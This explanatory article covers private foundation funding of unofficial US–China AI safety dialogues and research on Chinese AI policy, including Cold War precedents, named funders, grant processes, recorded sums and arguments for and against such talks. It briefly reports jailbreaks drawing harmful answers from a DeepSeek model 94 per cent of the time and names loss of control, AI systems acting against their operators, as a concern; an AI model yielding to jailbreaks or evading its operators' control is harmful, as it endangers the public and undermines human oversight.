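# Philanthropic funding of US–China AI safety dialogues and of research on Chinese AI policy

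## What unofficial US–China AI talks are and why foundations pay for them

Unofficial US–China talks on artificial intelligence (AI) are private meetings at which American and Chinese scientists, former officials and policy scholars discuss the technology's dangers without speaking for their governments. Think tanks and universities run most of them, and private foundations pay for many. Since about 2019, foundations have also supported organisations that work on AI safety inside China, and Western researchers who study how the Chinese state governs AI. Official talks have been scarce. The two governments first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Xu and Sun, 2024, *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*). The talks then lapsed until the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to restart them.

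### The three tracks

People who study diplomacy number the channels between two states. In Track 1, the official channel, diplomats, ministers or officers meet on instructions from their governments and can make commitments. In Track 2, which is unofficial, experts from both countries meet, and none of them speaks for a government. In Track 1.5, serving officials join outside experts but attend in a private capacity. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, by staff of the United States Institute of Peace, a body that Congress founded to work on conflicts abroad, gives much the same definitions. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two" in 1981.

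The distinction between Track 1.5 and Track II is not sharp. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has funded several US–China dialogues, and its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* rarely uses the label Track 1.5. Chinese participants need the Communist Party's permission to attend, and people on both sides expect to brief their officials afterwards. A former American official who took part in a dialogue on AI and biological risks told the news site DefenseScoop that every meeting surely included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans. The former official did not mind, reasoning that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would arrive faster.

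Organisers say much of the value lies outside the formal sessions. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, then talk more freely over dinner or, as several organisers told Founders Pledge, "at the bar". Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, attended several AI dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she said participants are also candid because they feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Other dialogues aim to produce a public text and accept that participants will be somewhat less frank as a result.

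### What such talks did in the Cold War

Unofficial talks between rival powers took place before the practice had a name. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met at Pugwash, in Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear disarmament, and the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have continued ever since. Their best-known contribution was to negotiations over a nuclear test ban, which needed a way to tell secret underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States proposed sending inspectors, and Soviet participants reacted badly. Scientists at Pugwash suggested using unmanned seismic detectors, or "black boxes", instead. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. Nobody installed the boxes, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 exempted underground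 tests, but Founders Pledge holds that the proposal got a deadlocked negotiation moving.

Scientists could suggest the black boxes and later drop the idea, whereas an official who suggested them first would have committed a government to them or embarrassed it. Unofficial talks have a similar use in US–China relations. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing cut off direct talks between the two militaries. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that Washington used Track II meetings to raise ideas about the level and topics of resumed talks, then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023.

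Talks between scientists also pass information between countries. The historian Matthew Evangelista, whom Founders Pledge cites, found that Moscow guarded even basic figures on Soviet and American forces so closely that Soviet moderates had to get them from foreign contacts. The talks also keep people in touch when official channels fail. American officials complain that the Chinese side often does not answer the military hotline between Washington and Beijing, the journalist Laurie Chen reported in May 2026. In 2020, Chinese officials used unofficial dialogues to signal their fear of an imminent American attack, according to a former US policymaker whom Founders Pledge interviewed. The warning reached the Pentagon, whose leaders telephoned their Chinese counterparts to deny that an attack was coming.

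Funders of today's AI talks rely on the Pugwash story, so it is fair to ask how far to trust it. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, paid for a literature review on Pugwash. In a 2019 post based on that review, it said the meetings seemed to be a case of strong philanthropic impact, but acknowledged that a literature review is not a detailed case study. Founders Pledge admits that participants in such talks have reasons to exaggerate their own role, and the historian Alison Kraft (2018) repeats Evangelista's remark that scholars know remarkably little about the impact of groups like Pugwash. The testimony of Wiesner and Seaborg is good evidence that a Pugwash idea reached the negotiators, but nobody has shown that the treaty would have failed without it.

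### The dangers on the agenda

Participants in the AI talks worry mainly about three things. The first is misuse by third parties, such as a terrorist or criminal group using a capable model from either country to design a pathogen or break into computer networks. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. The third is a military accident, in which automated weapons or warning systems react so fast, or mislead commanders so badly, that a crisis escalates before anyone decides that it should.

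In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen give close versions of all three as the reasons for Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Misuse by outsiders is probably the easiest for the two governments to discuss, since neither has to accuse the other. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aim of the official talks planned in 2026 as keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors". Their other priorities differ. American participants tend to raise cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while the Chinese side, according to NPR, thinks more about regime stability and making its own hardware.

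### Why private money pays

Governments have to answer for the meetings they pay for. Officials who want to try out an idea on a rival would like to be able to deny involvement if the talks leak or go badly, which is harder when their own budget covered the expenses. Sometimes they cannot pay at all, because talking to "the enemy" can be a political non-starter, as Founders Pledge puts it. Diplomats are also short of time and technical staff, so outsiders do part of their work with foundation money, an arrangement Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy".

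Governments can be involved in talks that private funders pay for. In the autumn of 1960 ten Soviet scholars, writers and administrators spent a week at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire with a group of Americans that included the former ambassador George Kennan. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960) reports that the Ford Foundation covered the costs of the meeting and of the American participants, and that the planners worked out their programme in consultation with the State Department. Two of the Americans present, Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow, joined the Kennedy White House a few months later. The US government had therefore helped plan the meeting, and soon had two people on its staff who had attended, without having to sponsor it. Some governments, however, fund Track II talks openly.

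Foundations can also keep supporting talks when administrations change. A new president may have no interest in a predecessor's negotiations, but a private dialogue can continue with the same people and even include officials who have just lost their jobs. In the China Focus prize essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), the recent graduate Yaqi Li draws the contrast with climate diplomacy, which depended on support from top leaders and shrank when the first Trump administration withdrew it.

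AI companies have far more money than the foundations, and they know the systems best. But they also have a commercial interest in the talks, because any understanding between Washington and Beijing about what a model may do would change their market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to bring the companies' expertise into its talks with China "while being aware of companies' own interests". Berger and Oehlsen argue that firms have comparatively weak commercial reasons to invest in safety. In September 2026 American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and NPR reported that the proposal was poorly received in China.

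A rich donor can also be a liability. The founder of Pugwash wrote to wealthy people for money, and most sent little or nothing, but the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and the Canadian-born businessman Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay for a conference. Eaton required that his be held in Pugwash, where he had a country lodge. He was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the conferences. The scientists eventually dropped him and then had trouble replacing his money. According to Open Philanthropy, the American branch estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year (about $410,000 in 2019 prices), and in most years it had roughly half that. Support from the Ford Foundation eased the shortage from 1965.

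Founders Pledge draws the lesson that today's dialogues should ideally have funders from neutral countries with no stake in the outcome, and that several should share the cost, so that neither side sees the meeting as an influence operation. The foundations that pay for US–China AI talks often share the cost, but most are American, and hardly any comes from a country that Beijing would call neutral.

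### Who the funders are

The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for grant seekers, calls it the biggest funder of AI safety "by far". It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures supplies most of the money, and Coefficient Giving's staff find and assess the grants.

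The new name reflects an effort to bring in other donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the organisation worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". It reports directing over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Each programme also became a separate fund, so people tracking the grants now have a page of featured grants for each fund instead of a single central database. The organisation does not claim to be neutral between the United States and China. Berger and Oehlsen think it "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI" over authoritarian states, a view in slight tension with paying for talks with one of them.

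The other funders are a mixed group, and for several of them AI is a side interest:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process that directs money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype.
- The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which grew out of the Hewlett-Packard computer fortune, made grants in 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, as its entry for the *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* shows.
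- The Berggruen Institute, the Los Angeles think tank of the investor Nicolas Berggruen, has paid for talks between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.
- The Minderoo Foundation, the Australian charity of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, has shared the cost of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.
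- The Ford Foundation, which paid for the Dartmouth meeting, gave Brookings a grant in 2019 for Track II dialogues on US–China relations in general, with no mention of AI.
- The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supports doctoral students through its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*.

### What the grants buy

Some of the money pays for dialogues. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists from China and the West to agree on joint statements about AI risk. The Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that runs them, started as a project inside the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). The Brookings–Tsinghua talks bring together national security specialists, and Brookings says they explore new issues before the two governments have fully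 developed their positions. These grants mostly pay for travel, venues, and briefings before and after meetings. They produce personal contacts between participants and sometimes a published text.

Other grants support organisations that work in China year-round. The main example is Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance and has hosted the safety forum at China's largest AI conference. These grants pay for staff who know Chinese laboratories and ministries first-hand. The money may be subject to Chinese rules on foreign nonprofits, which funders avoid when they pay for a meeting in a neutral country.

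Western scholars can study China without a Chinese partner or a visa, and the money never has to leave the West. Their readers are mostly Western officials, companies and other researchers who want to know what Chinese regulators require and what Chinese experts believe. An organisation can do more than one kind of work. Concordia AI, for example, has taken part in the international dialogues and has written with the Carnegie Endowment about AI safety as a global public good.

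## How such grants are made and the sums on record

Until January 2026, anyone in the world could apply to Open Philanthropy for money to work on AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that might keep AI under control. Most of the process is public because Open Philanthropy published its terms in a standing call for proposals. The call covered six subjects, which were technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, law, strategic analysis and international AI governance. Under the last of these, Open Philanthropy invited work to improve "coordination and cooperation among key state actors", which describes a US–China dialogue fairly well, although the call did not mention China.

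### From a one-hour form to a payment

An applicant began with an expression of interest, a short form that Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* advised people to finish within an hour. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks, and to most applicants within one. They rarely gave feedback. At this stage they looked mainly at three things:

- **Theory of change:** whether the project had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe.
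- **Track record:** whether the applicant had managed similar projects well, or showed other signs of being able to.
- **Strategic judgment:** whether the applicant made sensible decisions under uncertainty, explained the reasoning openly and kept a sense of scale.

Those who passed filled in a full proposal, which Open Philanthropy expected to take two to six hours, and waited up to three more weeks. Staff then examined the same three points more closely and also considered the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and size. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to identify the serious ways a project could fail, not to show that it was free of risk, and marked down indiscriminate lists. When assessing cost-effectiveness, staff counted the time the project would take from other people as well as its budget.

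If the proposal passed review, a staff member opened an investigation. The investigator and the applicant discussed the plan, changed it where necessary and agreed on a final budget. Before the investigation, the applicant had spent at most seven hours on forms and, if staff met their targets, six weeks waiting for answers. The call set no time limit for the investigation.

Open Philanthropy paid approved grants only if they passed legal checks. It accepted applications from any country, but organisations that US law does not recognise as charities needed additional checks. It also warned that other countries' rules on foreign funds could delay a grant, and China's rules are strict. Open Philanthropy could give general support, which the recipient may spend as it likes, only to American charities, their foreign equivalents and a class of American nonprofits that may lobby more freely than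 charities. A company could receive money only for a specific project, and Open Philanthropy expected such grants to be rare.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to a project was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. If the project went well, staff would consider renewing the grant, possibly at a larger scale. Open Philanthropy preferred to leave smaller projects to other funders, such as SFF and Founders Pledge, but would consider applicants those funders had turned down. Someone who wanted to hold a single small meeting might therefore have had to apply to another funder first.

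The call suited researchers better than organisers of dialogues. Open Philanthropy preferred proposals for research, training programmes, and general support for established organisations. It put workshops and conferences under "other projects", which it thought less likely to succeed by default. For research, it wanted a well-defined question with consequences for policy, a leader with a good record and, ideally, an established institution such as a think tank. An organisation that already ran a successful dialogue could ask for general support, but had to meet a higher standard.

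Open Philanthropy could also, with permission, pass an application on to more than twenty other donors. It estimated that these donors would give over $50 million in total to this kind of work in 2024, but said they did not act on most of its recommendations.

Demand soon exceeded what the staff could handle. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy kept the call open but raised the standard, and said it would now reject some proposals that it would previously have taken further. Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed the call on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more of their time finding important gaps themselves, according to its *Request for Proposals*. It still expected its total giving to AI governance to grow in 2026 and thought it likely that it would open further calls, but set no date. The closure probably matters most to newcomers, because organisations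 that Coefficient Giving already funds can presumably still contact their investigator directly, as Open Philanthropy had advised past grantees to do.

### Jaan Tallinn's two routes

SFF distributes Tallinn's money in two quite different ways, and the international dialogues have benefited from both.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes some grants through a yearly competition called the S-Process. According to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), twelve evaluators took part that year. For each applicant, an evaluator estimated how much good each additional dollar would do (a marginal utility function). The first $100,000 might keep a small group running, while the fifth $100,000 might add little. Tallinn made similar estimates of how far to defer to each evaluator. Software used these figures to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could then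 adjust the amounts.

The evaluators had differing priorities. Six worked on a main track, three on a track concerned with fairness and three on one concerned with freedom. The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) received $580,000, of which the main track recommended $545,000. The other $35,000 came from a calculated average of all the evaluators' estimates, and the fairness and freedom tracks recommended nothing. The Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group that studies Chinese technology policy and US–China relations, got half of its $219,000 from the fairness track.

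The other route is by invitation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* does not take applications. It consists of Tallinn, two advisers and a few anonymous voters, who approve or reject grants the committee itself proposes. In 2024 it gave $500,000 for general support of IDAIS.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is more restrictive about geography than Open Philanthropy was. Its 2026 rules allow it to recommend grants to charities in any country "except nations considered adversarial to the US". The rules do not name those nations, but a charity in Beijing may well be ineligible.

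### The grants on record

SAIF and IDAIS have received money from three funders. Besides the two SFF awards, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513. The Packard Foundation gave two twelve-month grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a research project on international AI governance at the Carnegie Endowment. Matt Sheehan, who specialises in China's AI policy, led the project. It received another $443,732 over two years in April 2025, this time through the call for proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*. The renewal came to about $222,000 a year, roughly a quarter less than the first grant and near the bottom of Open Philanthropy's usual range for new grantees.

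Support for the Oxford China Policy Lab grew instead. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $719,000 for the Lab, more than three times the previous year's figure. But $239,000 of that is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. SFF introduced these pledges to make grantees less dependent on a single source, and its software favoured applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way.

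The oldest grant in the table has no stated connection with AI. In August 2021 the Ford Foundation approved $209,000 for Beijing Grandview, a Chinese think tank, to hold Track II dialogues and do research on US–China relations over eighteen months. The table includes it as a rare recorded case of an American foundation paying a mainland Chinese organisation for such talks.

| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
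|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | Open Philanthropy | December 2023 | $1,167,513 (two grants) | Work on AI policy |
| IDAIS | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Initiative Committee | 2024 | $500,000 | General support |
| Safe AI Forum | Survival and Flourishing Fund, S-Process | 2024 | $580,000 | General support |
| IDAIS | Packard Foundation | 2025 | $300,000 | The dialogues |
| IDAIS | Packard Foundation | 2026 | $150,000 | Core support |
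| Carnegie Endowment (Sheehan) | Open Philanthropy | March 2022 | $597,717 | Research on international AI governance |
| Carnegie Endowment (Sheehan) | Open Philanthropy | April 2025 | $443,732 | Research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund, S-Process | 2024 | $219,000 | General support |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | Survival and Flourishing Fund, S-Process | 2025 | $719,000 ($239,000 of it conditional) | General support |
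| Beijing Grandview | Ford Foundation | August 2021 | $209,000 | Track II dialogues and research on US–China relations |

The awards to SAIF and IDAIS total $2,697,513, assuming the two SFF awards are separate. They almost certainly are, because SAIF applied for one and the Initiative Committee offered the other. SFF also lists FAR.AI as the recipient of the $580,000 and SAIF's own legal entity, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, as the recipient of the $500,000.

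FAR.AI appears because it was SAIF's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no legal status of its own. According to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, the arrangement began in 2023 and was always meant to be temporary. The Oxford China Policy Lab has a similar arrangement with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity. A search for these grants under the legal recipient's name could easily miss them.

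Sheehan's project has received $1,041,449. The Oxford China Policy Lab will have received $938,000 if it meets the conditions of the matching pledge. The ten entries in the table total about $4.9 million over five years.

### How large the sums are

These amounts are small, even by the standards of AI safety. In 2024 Open Philanthropy estimated that all philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from AI was probably less than $200 million a year. It expected $50 million or more of that to come from other donors it advised, which leaves at most about $150 million from Open Philanthropy and everyone else. Its two grants to SAIF equal a little under 1 per cent of that $150 million. It also cited roughly $10 billion for philanthropy on climate change in 2022, though it was unsure how comparable the two totals were.

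The dialogues received a larger share of Tallinn's giving. SFF's home page, as saved by Longterm Wiki in February 2026, shows $41 million in gifts and grants for 2024. The two awards to SAIF and IDAIS made up 2.6 per cent of that.

Some other organisations have received single grants larger than the recorded total for SAIF and IDAIS. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a general grant of $2.8 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that also trains people for careers in the field, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. This followed another general grant a month earlier. Coefficient Giving has since made much larger grants. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, which is more than eight times the recorded total for SAIF and IDAIS.

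Meetings cost less than a large research staff, and a dialogue can use only so much money before it becomes a different kind of event, so the low figures do not show that funders think little of dialogues. Open Philanthropy and SFF account for 83 per cent of the recorded money for SAIF and IDAIS, so the loss of either funder would leave a large funding gap. Packard's support makes the dialogues somewhat less dependent on funders whose main interest is AI risk, which may help with appearances as well as budgets. *International AI safety dialogues*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), advises organisers to seek impartial funders, as does Founders Pledge.

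### What the public record leaves out

The $4.9 million is a sum of known awards and understates philanthropic spending. It excludes the Berggruen and Minderoo money behind the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, the Future of Life Institute's doctoral fellowships, and whatever Chinese hosts spend on rooms, staff and travel. Coefficient Giving now lists only featured grants, so it may also have made grants that are not listed.

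SFF's lists are fuller but also incomplete. Neither Concordia AI nor ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, appears among its S-Process recommendations for 2024 or 2025, and SAIF is absent from the 2025 list, but SFF says it lists most of its recommendations, not all. It also warns that some may never become grants if Tallinn finds them too difficult to complete. If none of the $580,000 for SAIF was granted, the total for SAIF and IDAIS would drop to about $2.1 million.

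General support is harder to count because the recipient decides how to spend it. GovAI could use part of its $2.8 million to study China, and nobody outside the organisation could tell how much. The same is true of the $1,022,000 that SFF recommended in 2025 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute. Including such grants would inflate the total, but excluding them would probably miss some relevant work. The project grants also extend beyond China, as Sheehan's second one covers frontier AI companies too, and IDAIS brings in scientists from several countries.

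Grant descriptions are often too short to show exactly what the money paid for. Open Philanthropy described its grants to SAIF only as support for "its work on AI policy", without mentioning China or the international dialogues. SAIF is best known for those dialogues, but the description does not show that all $1,167,513 paid for them. Open Philanthropy's entry for Sheehan's first grant is equally brief, so there is no evidence that it was trying to be discreet. The word "China" appears in only three of the ten funding entries in the table: Ford's and the two for the Oxford China Policy Lab, where it is part of the name.

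Grantees can fill some of these gaps. Epoch AI publishes every donation of $70,000 or more, and for recent grants from Coefficient Giving it lists the month, the exact sum and usually the purpose. If an organiser of dialogues published a similar list, readers could see who paid and when, but they would need a budget for each meeting to see what the money bought.

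## Deciding whether to fund dialogue: the arguments for and against

One session of a Track II dialogue usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge. Its grants include $100,000 for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. A year of Matt Sheehan's project at the Carnegie Endowment cost Open Philanthropy about as much as one session. For a similar amount, then, a funder could pay for a meeting or for research, or it could decide that neither will help until Beijing's incentives change. Most people who debate the value of dialogue are thinking of official talks, so not all of their points apply to private meetings.

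### The case for talking

A dangerous AI model can do harm far from the country that built it. Christina Knight and Scott Singer point out in their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) that a person misusing one could live in "Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". They cite US government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from it 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American systems. The model is open-source, so American safety rules do little to protect Americans from it.

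In the written interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan, May 2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, warns of "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the least restrictive model available in either country. Chan thinks common standards would help prevent this, and that the two governments could take such practical steps without "broad trust".

Trust matters to the people who run the talks, and it comes slowly. R. David Edelman, who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he said the talks rest on a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and also takes part, called progress "very jagged", because some rounds seem to achieve nothing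 and then the talks suddenly become more productive. *Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar point about official negotiations. It finds that over 45 years, the officials who settled major issues between the two countries had taken the time to get to know each other. If a funder waits for a crisis before paying for meetings, participants will not have had those years to build relationships.

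Edelman, a former official, argues that unofficial talks never have more access than official ones but may produce better ideas, because officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies.

Talks can also show Americans what China is doing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported in July that former senior US officials saw value in the new official talks even if they were dialogue for its own sake. One of them, Jeannette Chu, was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu called talking a matter of "self-preservation" and said it is "how we get visibility into where China is going". Without it, Chu said, Washington would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

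This argument should appeal to people who distrust Beijing, since it does not depend on Chinese goodwill. But private funders can hardly use it in that form, because Chinese experts will be less willing to attend meetings that Americans advertise as a way to find weaknesses, and Founders Pledge says it does not want to facilitate spying. Founders Pledge hopes instead that each side will learn that the other's intentions are less threatening than it feared. It cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history partly because Soviet leaders apparently thought America's renunciation of such weapons was a trick, and suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. But Soviet and Western scientists were meeting at Pugwash throughout those years, so contact alone was not enough.

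How much Americans can learn from dialogue depends on what China already publishes. Beijing releases little about its nuclear forces, and *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro 2022) concludes that the United States "benefits greatly" from unofficial talks, even though Chinese participants typically share much less than Americans do. Chinese AI developers are more open and release many of their models, so talks on AI probably reveal more about official thinking and military plans than about the technology.

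### Three readings of the Geneva talks

Supporters and critics of dialogue both cite the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and broadly agree on what happened. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips.

They disagree about why. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, sees the meeting as evidence of bad faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a chance to get the technology it needs to catch up. Knight and Singer blame a mismatch of expertise and priorities. They would bring in people who understand the technology and are close to power, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that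 includes Tsinghua University. Hass blames poor preparation. On the Brookings podcast, he called the meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

Press coverage from the time complicates McGuire's version a little, because it suggests that the Americans also brought a complaint. Jamey Keaten and Kelvin Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, reported for the Associated Press that Beijing had indeed protested against "restrictions and pressure". But a US spokesperson said the American envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others.

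One meeting is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but a funder's decision depends heavily on the answer. If Beijing was acting in bad faith, unofficial talks will achieve little for now. If the problem was the guest list or the preparation, a private organiser can help with both.

### Pressure first

McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models from terrorists, and that cooperation will be necessary in the long run. But he argues that Washington "cannot just wish good faith cooperation from China into existence". As of May 2026, he put China about eight months behind the United States in AI. He says Beijing believes it can close that gap, so he expects it to refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up. He also writes that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages,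 and that some of them think Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Even if Beijing signed an agreement, he writes, nobody could verify it.

He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its controls on AI chips and hope China behaves well, wait for a disaster that frightens Beijing into cooperating, or apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in the controls. He favours pressure because Chinese firms depend on American computing power, and he expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing would then fear American systems enough to want limits on them and would expect to be caught if it cheated. In the meantime, he would allow official talks if they dealt only with safety and excluded export controls.

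Much of this argument concerns binding agreements, but supporters of dialogue mostly ask for less. Hass and Chan discuss nonbinding guidelines, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse, and an emergency hotline. McGuire grants that talks "could help establish relationships and lay the foundation for substantive negotiations", which is close to what funders of Track II say they are paying for. He objects that such talks will not change Beijing's mind by themselves, but few supporters claim they will.

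It is less clear that pressure would make Beijing willing to negotiate. A government that thinks strong powers use arms control to preserve their lead might be most suspicious when it is furthest behind. McGuire expects fear of American systems to outweigh that suspicion, but his main historical example does not test this, because on his account a shared scare led to agreement, rather than a widening technological lead. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators had no substantive results until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, then signed a hotline agreement and a test ban treaty within nine months.

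The same history gives funders a reason to start early. Scientists from both sides had been meeting at Pugwash for five years when the missile crisis came. A crisis can give leaders the will to act, but they still need proposals and people who know each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. Leaders may still leave the experts' work unused, as they did with the black boxes.

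### Leaks, propaganda and lost leverage

Critics also worry that talks will help China build better AI. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* distinguishes two ways this could happen. A participant might share knowledge of how to build more powerful systems or reveal how capable a country's or company's systems already are. The usual safeguard is to choose subjects that carry little risk of either.

Knight and Singer would let the two sides discuss how to test for dangers but not what the tests find. One kind of test measures whether an AI model helps people with varying expertise make dangerous compounds in a secure laboratory faster or more accurately than published literature would. The two countries could compare how they secure the laboratory and choose harmless substitutes for the compounds without revealing how their experts got the model to help. They could also discuss filters that block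 harmful content, but nothing that requires access to a model's inner workings.

That rule would keep out the most sensitive material, but some safety methods also make models more useful. Founders Pledge cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Organisers therefore need someone present who can tell when a discussion of safety has become engineering advice.

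Dialogue may also lend respectability to government propaganda. During the Cold War the Soviet and East German security services put money and agents into Western peace movements, and a Reagan administration official described people at Pugwash as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Today's participants face a similar problem when they hear a reassuring message. In nuclear talks that Founders Pledge helped fund, Chinese delegates said that China would not resort to atomic threats over Taiwan. Founders Pledge warns against taking such claims at face value and advises organisers to ask for evidence, debrief participants and compare what they heard with reports from other dialogues. It admits, however, that coordination between dialogues is "ad-hoc and highly limited". Funders who want a joint public statement should expect a greater risk of aiding propaganda, because a statement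 gives a government more to advertise than a private conversation does.

A more political objection is that talks may weaken the American position. CSIS reports that some analysts see coordination with China as a "trap", in which Beijing uses America's wish for help on shared problems to make it back off elsewhere. Other officials and experts fear that cooperation will make Washington less willing to tolerate friction, and so more likely to relax its export controls or soften its position on Taiwan. This is a serious concern about official talks, where negotiators can offer concessions that Track II participants cannot. But Track II participants could still persuade influential people that the rivalry is under control when it is not, and the safeguards against leaks would not prevent that.

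### When unofficial talks help

The most general review of the evidence is *Designing a Shared Future*, which RAND published around the start of 2024. It counted 30 current dialogues between the two countries, mostly on security and economics. According to the report, these had bridged gaps between official discussions and kept people in contact when relations were bad. But, as Shi reports in *US and China looking for 'sustainable' ways to live with each other*, it also called the dialogues "necessary but not sufficient" and "long on inspiring rhetoric and short on practical ideas". It added that growing mistrust was stifling their effects. To slow the decline in relations, it proposed a new dialogue on how both countries could meet their essential interests over the next five to thirty years.

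AI safety talks avoid some of these faults, because questions about testing and hotlines have practical answers. RAND researchers saw few common interests between the US and China beyond North Korea and preventing an arms race, but reducing the dangers of AI may now be another.

Cooperation between rivals has tended to work when both governments had selfish reasons for it. CSIS commissioned historical studies of several examples, including the American and Soviet campaign against smallpox. The Soviet Union kept importing infections from neighbouring countries, and the United States was spending heavily on a vaccine that sometimes had severe side effects. CSIS and Brookings then tried out the lessons at a four-day dialogue on farming and climate in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. They allowed more time than usual for walks and small groups, and many participants already knew each other. The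 organisers thought this made conversation more relaxed, which is plausible, but they were judging their own event and did not measure its effect on policy.

Statistical evidence is limited. Founders Pledge cites political scientist Tobias Böhmelt's work on conflict mediation, which suggests that official efforts are about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial ones support them, and that they generally do better than unofficial ones. Founders Pledge gives the figure little weight because disputes that attract several kinds of mediator may be easier to resolve.

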